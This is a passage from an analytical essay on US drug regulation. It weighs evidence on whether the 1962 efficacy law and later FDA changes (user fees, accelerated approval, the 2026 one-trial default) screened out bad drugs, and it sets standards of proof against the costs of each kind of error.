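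The panels on infections unanimously found that fixed combinations like Panalba worked no better than their ingredients used separately. Patients who took Panalba often recovered because the tetracycline worked, but the novobiocin added risk without demonstrated benefit. Herbert Ley, the FDA commissioner, testified that about one patient in five could expect an allergic or similar reaction to it. A smaller number suffered severe but temporary liver damage, and Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among users.

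Upjohn already had unfavorable evidence about Panalba. In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched its files and found controlled studies from 1960 and earlier that the company should have submitted under FDA rules. In one double-blind trial of 50 people with pneumonia, where neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug, Panalba worked no better than tetracycline alone. Other tests found that both ingredients reached lower blood levels in Panalba than when each was taken by itself.

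Upjohn answered that "no valid conclusions could be drawn" from these studies. A trial of 50 people could miss a modest benefit. But the company was claiming that Panalba was better than its ingredients, and it had no good trial to support that.

Peltzman had allowed doctors four years to learn a drug's true value, but Panalba, a fixed mixture of drugs, still had sales of $1.5 million a month in its eleventh year. Specialists had criticized such mixtures since they first appeared almost two decades earlier, yet fixed combinations of various kinds still made up 83 of the 200 most popular prescription drugs.

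### Ten doubtful drugs

The Drug Efficacy Study rated only drugs introduced before the law. To find out whether the law screened out bad drugs more than good ones, we also need ratings of the drugs that came after it. Peltzman took these from a 1971 guide by the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. He counted a drug as doubtful if the guide called it ineffective or called its evidence inconclusive, even if the guide recommended it for some conditions. He put a drug in a middle group if it was no better than a cheaper alternative or less effective than another drug.

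The table combines Peltzman's counts, his forecast of 41 new chemical entities a year without the law, and the 16.1 a year that companies actually introduced. He did not make this calculation himself.

| Rating | Drugs from 1960–62 | Drugs from 1964–70 | Expected per year without the law | Estimated per year under the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 8 (10%) | 2 (2%) | 4.1 | 0.3 | −92% |
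| No better than an alternative | 8 (10%) | 7 (7%) | 4.1 | 1.2 | −71% |
| Effective | 64 (80%) | 85 (90%) | 32.8 | 14.6 | −56% |
| All rated drugs | 80 | 94 | 41.0 | 16.1 | −61% |

If these figures are right, the law kept out a much larger share of doubtful drugs than of effective ones. But effective drugs were so much more common that patients lost about five of them for every doubtful drug they avoided. The false rejection rate, counting drugs that companies never submitted, would be 56%. About 73% of all the missing drugs would have been effective.

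If Congress had instead limited companies to 16.1 new drugs a year, chosen at random, about 12.9 would have been effective and 1.6 doubtful. The law did better, but the difference was fewer than two additional effective drugs and about one fewer doubtful drug a year.

These results depend on very few drugs. With two more doubtful drugs in the later group, the fall in doubtful drugs would have been 83% instead of 92%. Peltzman's statistical test of the three ratings gave a p-value of 0.067, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time even if a drug's rating had nothing to do with when it was introduced. That is suggestive, but it falls short of the usual 5% threshold.

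The guide also left out 31 of the 111 drugs from 1960–62 and 19 of the 113 from 1964–70. Some may have been too specialized, and others may have already fallen out of use. If all of them were doubtful, doubtful drugs fell by 79% and effective ones by 49%. The law would still look selective, although the earlier drugs would look much worse.

Peltzman's forecast affects the size of both declines, but under any forecast an effective drug was about five times as likely as a doubtful one to reach the market despite the law. The FDA's yearly list has a narrower count of new compounds, which averaged 20 a year in 1960–62 and 13 in 1963–70. With those numbers and the same ratings, effective drugs fell by only about 25% and doubtful ones by 86%. The law looks considerably better on that count, especially since it may not have caused the whole decline.

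A more basic problem is that the ratings partly measure how much evidence a drug had rather than how well it worked. After 1962 a company had to run controlled trials before it could sell a drug, so the guide's reviewers were more likely to find trials supporting the later drugs. An older drug could work just as well and still get a doubtful rating because nobody had tested it properly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better evidence about equally good drugs.

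### Did the law work like a blind quota?

Peltzman reached a less favorable conclusion by converting the ratings into dollars. He treated all spending on doubtful drugs as waste. If a drug was only as good as a cheaper one, he counted the difference in price as waste. If a drug was less effective than another, he assumed that patients could have had the same benefit for half the price of the better drug.

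Waste on a typical year's new drugs fell 80%, from $17.3 million before the law to $3.4 million after it. Consumer surplus fell by almost the same proportion, 81%, so waste stayed at about a third of the surplus. Peltzman concluded that the law had reduced waste only by reducing the number of new drugs, and that "an arbitrary marketing quota" would have produced much the same results.

This comparison makes the law look bad partly because his surplus formula squares the new drugs' market share. Waste fell by 80% while new drugs' share of prescriptions fell by only 64%, so the waste per new-drug prescription fell by nearly half. We would expect that drop if the law screened out bad drugs, but not if it only limited the number of new drugs regardless of quality.

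Peltzman's calculation also omits most of the products the experts liked least. He noted that the guide was "extensively critical of combination drugs", but left them out because the waste was too hard to calculate. Of the psychiatric products that the Drug Efficacy Study considered, the FDA later withdrew 16 of the 19 combinations but only 17 of the 49 others. Companies also introduced far fewer combinations after 1962. The law probably did more good among combinations than among the new compounds Peltzman studied.

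Even so, he had a reasonable explanation for why the law made so little difference to new compounds. Doctors gradually stopped prescribing many of the compounds that the guide rated poorly, so companies already earned more from drugs that worked. The guide rated 80% of the new compounds from before the law as effective, which left few bad ones to screen out.

### Promising treatments that failed

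Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death. In the 1980s doctors had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these extra beats, and it was reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The FDA approved both because they controlled irregular rhythms, without requiring proof that patients lived longer. Many doctors then prescribed them to heart attack survivors who had few symptoms or none.

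The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test this treatment. The researchers first made sure that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to take that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*.

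| | Patients | Deaths in about ten months | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor who treated twenty patients with them would have seen their heart tracings improve. There would have been perhaps one more death than usual, in a group where some deaths were likely anyway. Doctors were therefore unlikely to discover the harm from experience, however long the drugs stayed on sale.

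The trial is a strong argument for testing whether treatments help patients, but a weaker one for the 1962 law, because both drugs had already met the FDA's standard of proof. The agency had accepted a reduction in irregular heartbeats as evidence of benefit, and the trial that revealed the deaths was sponsored by a public institute rather than a company seeking approval.

Failures in late-stage trials support the law more directly. Companies usually run these large, final trials before applying for approval, normally after a drug has shown promise in smaller ones. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development and Publication of Trial Results* (Hwang et al., 2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered this stage between 1998 and 2008. Of these, 344 (54%) failed. Companies abandoned 195 because they did not work well enough, 59 over safety and 74 for commercial reasons.

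The failure rate has remained high. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, found that in 2011–20 about 42% of programs in late-stage trials did not lead to an application for approval. About 9% of the applications then failed, so nearly half of the programs ended without approval.

Companies had paid for the earlier research themselves and had a strong incentive to choose drugs that worked, yet they were often wrong. If the FDA had approved all 640 drugs in Hwang and colleagues' study right after the middle stage of trials, as Wardell wanted for most drugs, patients could have received as many as 254 that later failed on efficacy or safety. Some of those 254 probably worked, because an effective drug can fail a trial by chance, and some of the drugs that companies dropped for commercial reasons probably didn't work. We also can't use these rates to estimate how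 many drugs were useless before 1962, because companies now work on different diseases and test their drugs differently.

### Who would pay for the proof?

Supporters of the law argue that it leads companies to produce evidence, as well as using that evidence to screen drugs. A good trial is expensive, and the company that pays for it can't keep all the benefit, because makers of similar drugs can point to the same result if it succeeds. By 1969, according to the *Hynson* opinion, American companies sold about five identical or similar drugs for every one with its own approved application. A company that suspects its drug is useless does better not to test it, or to leave the results in a file, as Upjohn did. Doctors who can't tell which claims are honest may then distrust all of them, including claims for good drugs.

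When every company has to prove its claims, doctors can learn something from a drug's approval that they can't learn from advertising. Peltzman wrote that if doctors had badly needed independent evaluation, the law could have made new drugs more valuable and even led companies to introduce more of them. But demand for new drugs fell after 1962, which is evidence against a large gain in trust, at least in the 1960s. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of the earlier demand may have rested on exaggerated claims, and doctors may have needed more time to appreciate the new standard.

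The effect on medical research is harder to measure. Steven Galson, who directed the FDA's drug center in the 2000s, said that controlled trials were "still developing" before 1962 and that the law "contributed greatly" to making them the standard. But Galson was defending the agency's record. Controlled trials were already spreading before the law passed. Researchers had begun using them for psychiatric drugs around 1955, and Upjohn had already paid for its trial of Panalba. The law probably made good trials much more common, but some companies and researchers would have run them anyway.

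Private experts also evaluated drugs, and they were right about antibiotic combinations long before the FDA acted. Mintz reports that the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs had condemned fixed-ratio combinations for at least a dozen years. But almost half of the association's income came from drug advertising in its journal. In 1960 a former chairman of the council told its members that no antibiotic combination was justified, while the journal carried 18 full pages of advertisements for them. In 1969 the journal refused to publish a warning from the chairmen of the five infection panels, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed it instead. Private medicine did supply the information, but it had to compete with a great deal of advertising.

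Critics of the FDA have a good reply based on off-label use. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may legally prescribe it for others, and nobody has to prove to the FDA that it works for those. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) proposes comparing this "relatively unregulated market" with the market for approved uses. Doctors learn about off-label uses from journals, colleagues and independent trials, and some of these uses prove valuable, such as propranolol for angina. The critics argue that if doctors can judge a drug's second use without the FDA, they could judge its first use too.

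But a drug's second use benefits from the testing that the law required for the first. By then doctors know much more about its dose and side effects, and they know that it works for at least one condition. Much off-label use is also unproven. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) examined American doctors' use of 160 common drugs in 2001. About 21% of that use was off-label, and 73% of the off-label use had little or no scientific support. Many of those treatments may have helped patients anyway. But the share of off-label use without good evidence was about as high as the share the Drug Efficacy Study had found among companies' claims in the 1960s.

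## What happened when review was sped up and the standard eased?

Since 1992 the FDA has reviewed applications much faster and, for many drugs, accepted less evidence. People often treat these two changes as one. Faster review probably removed most of the American lag behind Britain. The effect of accepting less evidence is harder to judge. The FDA eased its standard for some types of drug over three decades, and its broadest change, announced in February 2026, is too recent to have produced results.

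### Paying for faster review

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency promises to decide most applications by a target date, typically within six to ten months. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market, but reviewers are under pressure to decide.

The average approval time fell from 34 months to 16 after the law, according to a *Health Affairs* study reported by PharmaTimes. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since the FDA had already created a faster process for HIV drugs in 1988. But understaffing had been a main cause of the delays, and the fees paid for more reviewers.

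By 2006 companies were paying 42.5% of the FDA drug center's budget, or about $220 million of $518 million, according to the National Academies. Most of the added staff worked on shortening reviews. The National Academies warned that limited resources could keep the center from promptly detecting the risks of new drugs once they were on sale. Prompt detection mattered more as reviews got faster, because patients were taking new drugs sooner.

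### Life-years gained and lost

In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster review under the first two versions of the fee law gave companies $7 billion to $11 billion from earlier drug sales and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion in surplus. If a year of life is worth $100,000, the total of $14 billion to $31 billion equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

They estimated that nine drugs that later left the market for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. This is an upper limit because they attributed every death from those drugs to faster review. On these figures, the gain from faster review was between 2.5 and 5.5 times the loss.

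The losses in this comparison are estimated deaths, but the gains are dollars converted into years of life, and about a third to a half of those dollars went to companies. Nobody counted patients who lived longer because a drug arrived early. The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a year of life. A later paper by Philipson and Sun puts the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the greatest possible safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The higher cost estimate is based on $300,000 for each lost year and is nearly as large as the lower estimate of the gain.

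The death count is a bigger problem because Philipson and colleagues took it from reports of side effects that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA, and most side effects are never reported. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 to 2004, this method gives 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues compared heart attacks among members of a California health plan who took Vioxx and members who took similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. They assumed 44% were fatal, which implies about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a model built on assumptions.

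Philipson and colleagues assumed that each of these deaths meant 16.2 lost years of life. Applying that assumption to Graham's figures gives 630,000 to 1 million life-years lost from Vioxx alone, at least twice their highest estimate of the life-years gained from the whole law.

But faster review did not cause all of that loss. A slower review would have prevented all of it only if the reviewers had used the extra time to discover the danger and had refused the drug. If they had instead approved Vioxx 18 months later and it had left the market on the same date, patients would have taken it for about three and a half years instead of five. That might have avoided 30% of the harm, or roughly 190,000 to 300,000 life-years. The true figure is probably lower, because fewer people take a drug in its first months on sale. Even so, the harm from approving one widely used drug earlier could have been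 about as large as the estimated benefit of faster access to all the others. The claim that faster review clearly saved more years of life than it took therefore needs better evidence than these estimates.

### Did faster review let in more dangerous drugs?

The *Health Affairs* study also compared safety problems before and after the fee law. FDAnews reports that 21.2% of drugs approved before the law eventually received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or left the market for safety reasons. The figure was 26.7% for drugs approved afterward. This comparison can't separate the effect of speed from other changes. Companies were developing different kinds of drugs by the 1990s, and the FDA may have become quicker to issue warnings.

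In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) tried to isolate the effect of review speed on reports of serious reactions to drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. Olson allowed for how many people used each drug, their age, sex and illnesses, the drug's novelty, and whether it had been launched abroad. Drugs with faster reviews still had more such reports. Once Olson also allowed for speed, the fees themselves made little difference, which is evidence against the suspicion that the FDA had become lenient toward the companies paying it.

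Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002 and found that review time itself had no clear effect on side effects. Drugs that were more novel did have more serious side effects.

The studies probably disagree because speed is hard to separate from novelty. The FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs that promise a real advance, and doctors know least about the dangers of those drugs. If researchers measure novelty imperfectly, some of its risk will look like an effect of speed. Olson's sample also includes two years before the fee law, when reviews were slow, and this wider range of speeds could make an effect easier to detect. Both studies rely on voluntary reports, and doctors may report more reactions to drugs that are new or in the news.

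The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its target date with drugs it approved at other times. According to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008), withdrawals were 5.5 times as common among the drugs approved just before the deadline, and black-box warnings were 4.4 times as likely. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the withdrawal figure is based on a small number of cases.

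Carpenter's finding is compatible with Grabowski's. Carpenter's comparison group includes drugs that were approved early because the evidence was clear, and there is nothing dangerous about approving those quickly. The risk may come from reviewers who still have doubts as the deadline approaches and approve the drug anyway. Difficult applications also take longer, so some of the drugs approved just before a deadline would have been riskier under any system. Since the evidence against fast review in general is mixed, a sensible response would be to let reviewers extend the deadline for drugs they still doubt.

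### Indirect measures of benefit

In 1992 the FDA also introduced accelerated approval, which changed what a company has to prove. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement expected to predict a benefit to patients, and run a confirmatory trial afterward. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

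The law still requires substantial evidence, but the evidence can now be about the surrogate. For example, a company must show convincingly that its drug shrinks tumors, and the FDA must judge that shrinkage is "reasonably likely" to mean a benefit. Such a judgment can be badly wrong, as it was with the two heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the status of those uses was as follows:

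| Outcome | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 7 | 15% |

Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA had converted some of the others to regular approval based on another indirect measure, such as the time before a tumor grew again. About a fifth of these approvals were false acceptances if we count only the ten withdrawn uses, and more than half were if we count every use without a proven benefit. The true share is probably between the two, because a trial can miss a real benefit and some trials had not finished.

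These mistakes also have to be weighed against the earlier access that other patients gained. People with advanced cancer could take the 20 beneficial treatments while the confirmatory trials were still running, and many of them would have died before the results came in.

When a confirmatory trial is delayed, the burden of proof effectively shifts. The company can already sell the drug, so it has less reason to finish a trial that might lead to the drug's withdrawal. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval, and by speeding up the procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company fails to complete the trial.

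That law does not cover every drug approved on indirect evidence. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of adult cancer drug approvals over the past two decades. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. A regular approval does not depend on a later trial to confirm the benefit, so counting only accelerated approvals understates how much the FDA relies on indirect evidence.

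### One trial becomes common

In 1997 Congress amended the definition of substantial evidence, allowing the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials, if it determined "based on relevant science" that this was enough. Confirmatory evidence can include trials of the same drug in a related disease, or laboratory findings about how the drug works. The FDA still treated two trials as the general rule, and a company that wanted to run only one had to persuade the agency that one was enough.

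The exception to the two-trial standard became very common. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of 49 new medicines in 2020 reached the market with one pivotal trial. Over the five years to early 2026, the share was about 60%, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Many of these drugs treated cancer or rare diseases, where a second trial can be unethical or impossible to fill because there are too few patients.

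*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) traced the trend from 2016 to 2024 across 6,763 studies linked to newly approved drugs. The number of studies supporting each approval declined steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Companies sponsored a growing share of the studies, while the share supported by the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, shrank. On average, sponsors took longer than the one year allowed by law to post their results publicly.

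Kaplan's worry that approvals now rest on weaker evidence is fair, but the number of studies is a crude measure of evidence. A trial of 10,000 patients can be more convincing than two trials of 200. And if companies develop more drugs for rare diseases, the average number of studies will fall even if the FDA treats each type of drug as before.

Kaplan compares the periods before and after the 21st Century Cures Act, a December 2016 law that encouraged the FDA to be more flexible about evidence. Companies must have designed most of the trials behind the 2017 approvals years earlier, so the law can't explain why a single study became the most common basis for approval that year. The 1997 provision and the growth of cancer and rare-disease drugs are more likely causes.

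### The new default

On February 18, 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's center for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the FDA's "default position" for new drugs. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), companies used to have to explain why one trial was enough, and now FDA reviewers would have to explain why it was not. Companies would still have to prove that their drugs work.

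Makary and Prasad argued that the two-trial rule dated from a time when scientists understood much less biology. A second trial guards against a lucky result, but researchers can now also check whether a drug hits its intended target and whether related measurements change as expected. The officials added that two badly designed trials can give false reassurance, because repeating a trial doesn't correct for a poor comparison treatment or a misleading endpoint.

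They also expected savings, putting the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and predicted "a surge in drug development" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). They suggested that cheaper development could lower prices, but that is less certain, since a company with a patent can charge what buyers will pay even if its own costs fall.

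A second trial is still useful, though the officials were right that quality matters more than the number of trials. Makary had said earlier that one well-designed trial could have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS. A larger trial reduces the role of chance, but a second trial protects better against a hidden bias in how one team ran its study.

Makary and Prasad kept the right to demand more trials when a drug works in a vague or nonspecific way, when it was tested on short-term or surrogate outcomes, or when its trial has some other weakness. These exceptions could cover a great many drugs, so the effect of the new default depends on how often reviewers use them.

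Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug center for more than twenty years, thought the change made scientific sense. She told the Associated Press that it would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, because the agency was already approving cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive named eye disease, psychiatry, immunology and cardiology as likely beneficiaries. Common diseases are also where a second trial is easiest to run and where a wrongly approved drug would reach the most patients.

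Other former officials objected mostly to how the FDA had made the decision. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the scientific factors reasonable but said a short journal article left no room for the necessary details. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked which data and experts had informed the decision, and said it was "very dangerous" for a two-page editorial to transform drug review. He also warned that companies and investors need predictable rules, so a bold change announced this way might discourage the drug development it was meant to encourage.

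Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer center, became head of its drug center in November 2025 and left within weeks. BioSpace's *It's Official* recounts his claim that, before he had made up his mind about the one-trial policy, the agency asked him to approve a press release on it that already contained a quotation in his name.

The same leaders were demanding more evidence elsewhere. The FDA had just refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because it considered the company's trial inadequate. It changed course on the day of the one-trial announcement, after Moderna agreed to run another study in older people. Prasad had also turned down several gene therapies and other experimental treatments for lack of convincing evidence. Companies could not safely assume from the announcement that the FDA would now accept less evidence from them, and Woodcock said of the change that "implementation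 will be everything".

### Treatments for a handful of patients

Even one ordinary trial may be impossible for a treatment tailored to a mutation that only a few people carry. On February 23, 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on such cases, called the plausible mechanism framework. It concentrates on gene editing and on drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within the cell. Arnold & Porter lists five things a company would have to show:

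1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or on something closely connected to it.
3. Doctors know how the disease progresses in untreated patients.
4. The treatment reached its target, for example by correcting the faulty gene.
5. Patients improved, or their disease took a better course.

The third item takes the place of a control group. If patients with a disease always lose the ability to walk by age five, and a treated child is still walking at eight, researchers have good reason to credit the treatment. If the disease varies a lot from one patient to the next, they can't draw that conclusion, and the framework is of little use. Researchers also can't detect an uncommon side effect in a handful of patients, so the FDA expects companies to keep collecting safety data after approval.

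The draft treats this package as one adequate and well-controlled investigation with confirmatory evidence, a combination Congress allowed in 1997, so it creates no new legal standard. For these patients, the usual alternative to weaker evidence is no treatment, because no company could enroll enough people to meet the ordinary standard. The case for easing the standard is therefore stronger here than for common diseases. But the draft does not rule out using the framework more widely, and FDA officials have said that it could apply to some treatments for common diseases.

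### What binds the FDA in December 2026

Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, written by lawyers who advise drug companies, noted that the FDA could reverse the one-trial default at any time because it appeared in neither a regulation nor official guidance. Legal experts told STAT that it was unclear whether the agency could drop the two-trial standard altogether. The 1997 provision applies when the FDA determines that one trial is sufficient, which suggests a judgment about a particular drug more than a rule for nearly all drugs.

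In June 2026 the FDA put much of the policy into a draft revision of its guidance on substantial evidence. Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets the draft as making one trial the new default. The draft's wording is more demanding than the February article's. Under the draft, the FDA generally expects a company relying on one trial to have either strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials, or a trial that is "highly persuasive".

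A highly persuasive trial would typically run at many hospitals, include a broad range of patients, and measure something like death or irreversible harm. Its secondary results should agree with its main result. If scientists had little reason to expect the drug to work, the company might also need to meet a stricter statistical threshold. An international trial should include enough American patients, a milder version of the preference for American evidence that delayed drugs before 1975.

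Makary resigned on May 12, 2026, before the draft appeared, and other senior officials left after him. Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) calls his habit of announcing changes through press releases, podcasts and public events "podium policy", and questions how much of it would last. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disowned some of it in a letter to Representative Diana DeGette. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that he wrote that neither the original journal article on plausible mechanisms nor an article that would have tightened the requirements for certain cancer cell therapies was FDA policy. DeGette had not asked about the one-trial article.

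| Change | Form | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| One trial plus confirmatory evidence may suffice | Statute, 1997 | Yes, but the FDA decides when to use it |
| FDA may require confirmatory trials to be under way before accelerated approval | Statute, 2022 | Yes |
| Plausible mechanism framework | Draft guidance, February 2026 | No |
| One trial as the default | Journal article, February 2026 | No |
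| How one trial can meet the standard | Draft guidance, June 2026 | No |

Final guidance would not bind the FDA either, although reviewers and companies usually follow it. The public could comment on the June draft until September 22. The agency's leadership changed again on November 30, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner in place of Diamantas, who was leaving. The White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent post earlier that month, and Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before the end of President Trump's term. A company starting a five-year development program in December 2026 can rely on the 1997 statute, but not on the FDA continuing to treat one trial as the default.

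### How much of the lag was slow review?

The fee law was close to an experiment on this question, because it sped up review while still requiring proof of efficacy. Approval times fell by an average of 18 months. In the decade before the law, Britain led the United States by an average of 1.9 years, or about 23 months, so slow review could account for roughly three-quarters of that lag.

This estimate is rough because the two averages cover different drugs and years, and British regulators also took time to review applications. Companies may have applied sooner in the United States once they expected a quick answer, so faster review may also have reduced the delay before applications arrived. But the American lag disappeared after 1992, as we would expect if slow review had been the main cause.

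Reviews were probably slow in part because the 1962 law gave the FDA so much more evidence to read. But the agency later halved its approval times with more staff and firm deadlines, so applications must have spent much of the wait in a queue, as Pfizer's did.

The remaining quarter of the lag does not include all the delay the standard caused, because Britain also required proof of efficacy by then and any delay that both countries imposed cancels out. Gibson Dunn estimates that a second pivotal trial typically adds two to four years and $50 million to $500 million to a drug's development. Even two years is more than the 18 months that faster review saved. Companies can often run both trials at once, which saves time but means paying for the second before they know whether the first has succeeded.

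Slow review therefore explains most of the delay between countries, but the standard of proof probably explains more of the total delay between discovering a drug and selling it. The standard also matters more for drug loss, because faster review helps companies that have already paid for their trials but does little for a drug whose maker could never afford them.

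## How strict should the proof be, given the cost of each error?

The right standard of proof depends on how likely claims are to be true and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If half of the drugs in late-stage trials work, the FDA should require a second successful trial only when approving a useless drug does nearly four times as much harm as refusing a good one. But that figure holds only if companies would test the same drugs under either standard. In practice, companies choose what to test knowing what the FDA will accept, and a lenient standard could make it profitable to test drugs that almost certainly don't work.

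### The expected cost of a standard

Let *q* be the probability that a claim is true before anyone looks at the evidence. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate (the share of false claims that the reviewer accepts) and *b* the false rejection rate. Each false acceptance costs *A* and each false rejection costs *R*, in any common unit, such as years of healthy life. The average loss per claim is then

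(1 − *q*)*aA* + *qbR*.

With the same trials, a stricter passing score lowers *a* but raises *b*, so a regulator can't reduce both kinds of loss just by being more careful. Seidman quotes the economist Stanley Lebergott, who told Senator Nelson's subcommittee in 1973 that it was "choosing one set of deaths and suffering and illness and cost against another".

For a single claim there is a simpler version. Suppose that, after seeing all the evidence, the reviewer thinks the claim has probability *x* of being true. Accepting it costs (1 − *x*)*A* on average, and refusing it costs *xR*. Accepting is therefore better when

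*x* / (1 − *x*) > *A* / *R*.

The reviewer should accept a claim when the odds that it is true are greater than the harm of a false acceptance divided by the harm of a false rejection. If a false acceptance does three times as much harm, the odds must be better than 3 to 1, which means a probability above 75%. If a false rejection does four times as much harm, a probability above 20% is enough. In that case the reviewer would sometimes approve a drug that probably doesn't work, because patients have so much to gain if it does.

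### One trial or two?

Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, half of which work. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, and an effective one has a 90% chance. The FDA could apply any of these standards:

| Standard | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One successful trial | 12.5 | 50 |
| Two successful trials | 0.3 | 95 |
| At least one success in two trials | 24.7 | 5 |

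Requiring a second success keeps out about 12.2 more useless drugs but also rejects 45 more effective ones. It reduces total harm only if accepting a useless drug does more than about 3.7 times (45 ÷ 12.2) as much harm as rejecting an effective one.

The acceptance rule gives the same answer. The second trial changes the decision only for drugs that pass the first trial and fail the second. That group has 45 effective drugs and 12.2 useless ones, so the odds that a drug in it works are 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. Refusing these drugs makes sense only if approving a useless drug is more than about 3.7 times as bad as refusing an effective one.

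The break-even ratio depends heavily on the share of drugs that work. About half of late-stage programs fail, so 50% is a reasonable average, but it will be wrong for many diseases. If only 10% of the drugs work, the second trial is worthwhile even when a false acceptance does less than half as much harm as a false rejection. Smaller trials raise the ratio. If an effective drug has only an 80% chance of passing each trial, the ratio rises from 3.7 to 6.6, because more of the drugs that fail the second trial are good ones.

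The calculation also leaves out delay. Suppose the company runs the second trial after the first, adding two years, and a good drug is useful for 15 years before something better replaces it. Each of the 405 good drugs that pass both trials then loses two-fifteenths of its value. Together, those losses equal the harm from refusing 54 good drugs, and the break-even ratio rises to about 8.

A single trial with twice as many patients would make better use of the same number of volunteers than two separate trials. If the FDA set the passing score so that a useless drug had the same 1-in-1,600 chance as under the two-trial standard, an effective drug would pass about 91% of the time, and the FDA would refuse about 44 good drugs instead of 95. The two-trial standard refuses more because a drug with one excellent result and one near miss fails, even if the combined evidence is very strong. However,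 these figures account only for chance, and a second trial by different researchers also guards against hidden bias. The one-trial default that the FDA announced in 2026 also requires confirmatory evidence, which should push the false acceptance rate below 2.5%, though nobody yet knows how far.

### A different standard for each disease

A patient with pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a useless drug but much to lose if a good one never arrives. A patient with a milder disease may lose more from side effects. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) uses this difference to calculate the best false acceptance rate for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States.

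They measured the harm of refusing a good drug by the severity of the disease, using a national study of illness in 2010. For each disease, they added the number of deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was. Mild anemia has a weight of 0.005, and the last phase of cancer without medication 0.519. They divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula gave 0.07 for injuries from medical treatment, and they used that as the harm of approving an ineffective drug for any disease.

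They also counted harm during the trial. Patients who receive an ineffective drug suffer its side effects, and every extra patient delays an effective drug for everyone else. They assumed that the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group reduces an effective drug's value by 4%, and that every drug has a 50% chance of working. They then looked for the trial size and passing score that minimized the expected loss.

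| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best false acceptance rate | Best false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
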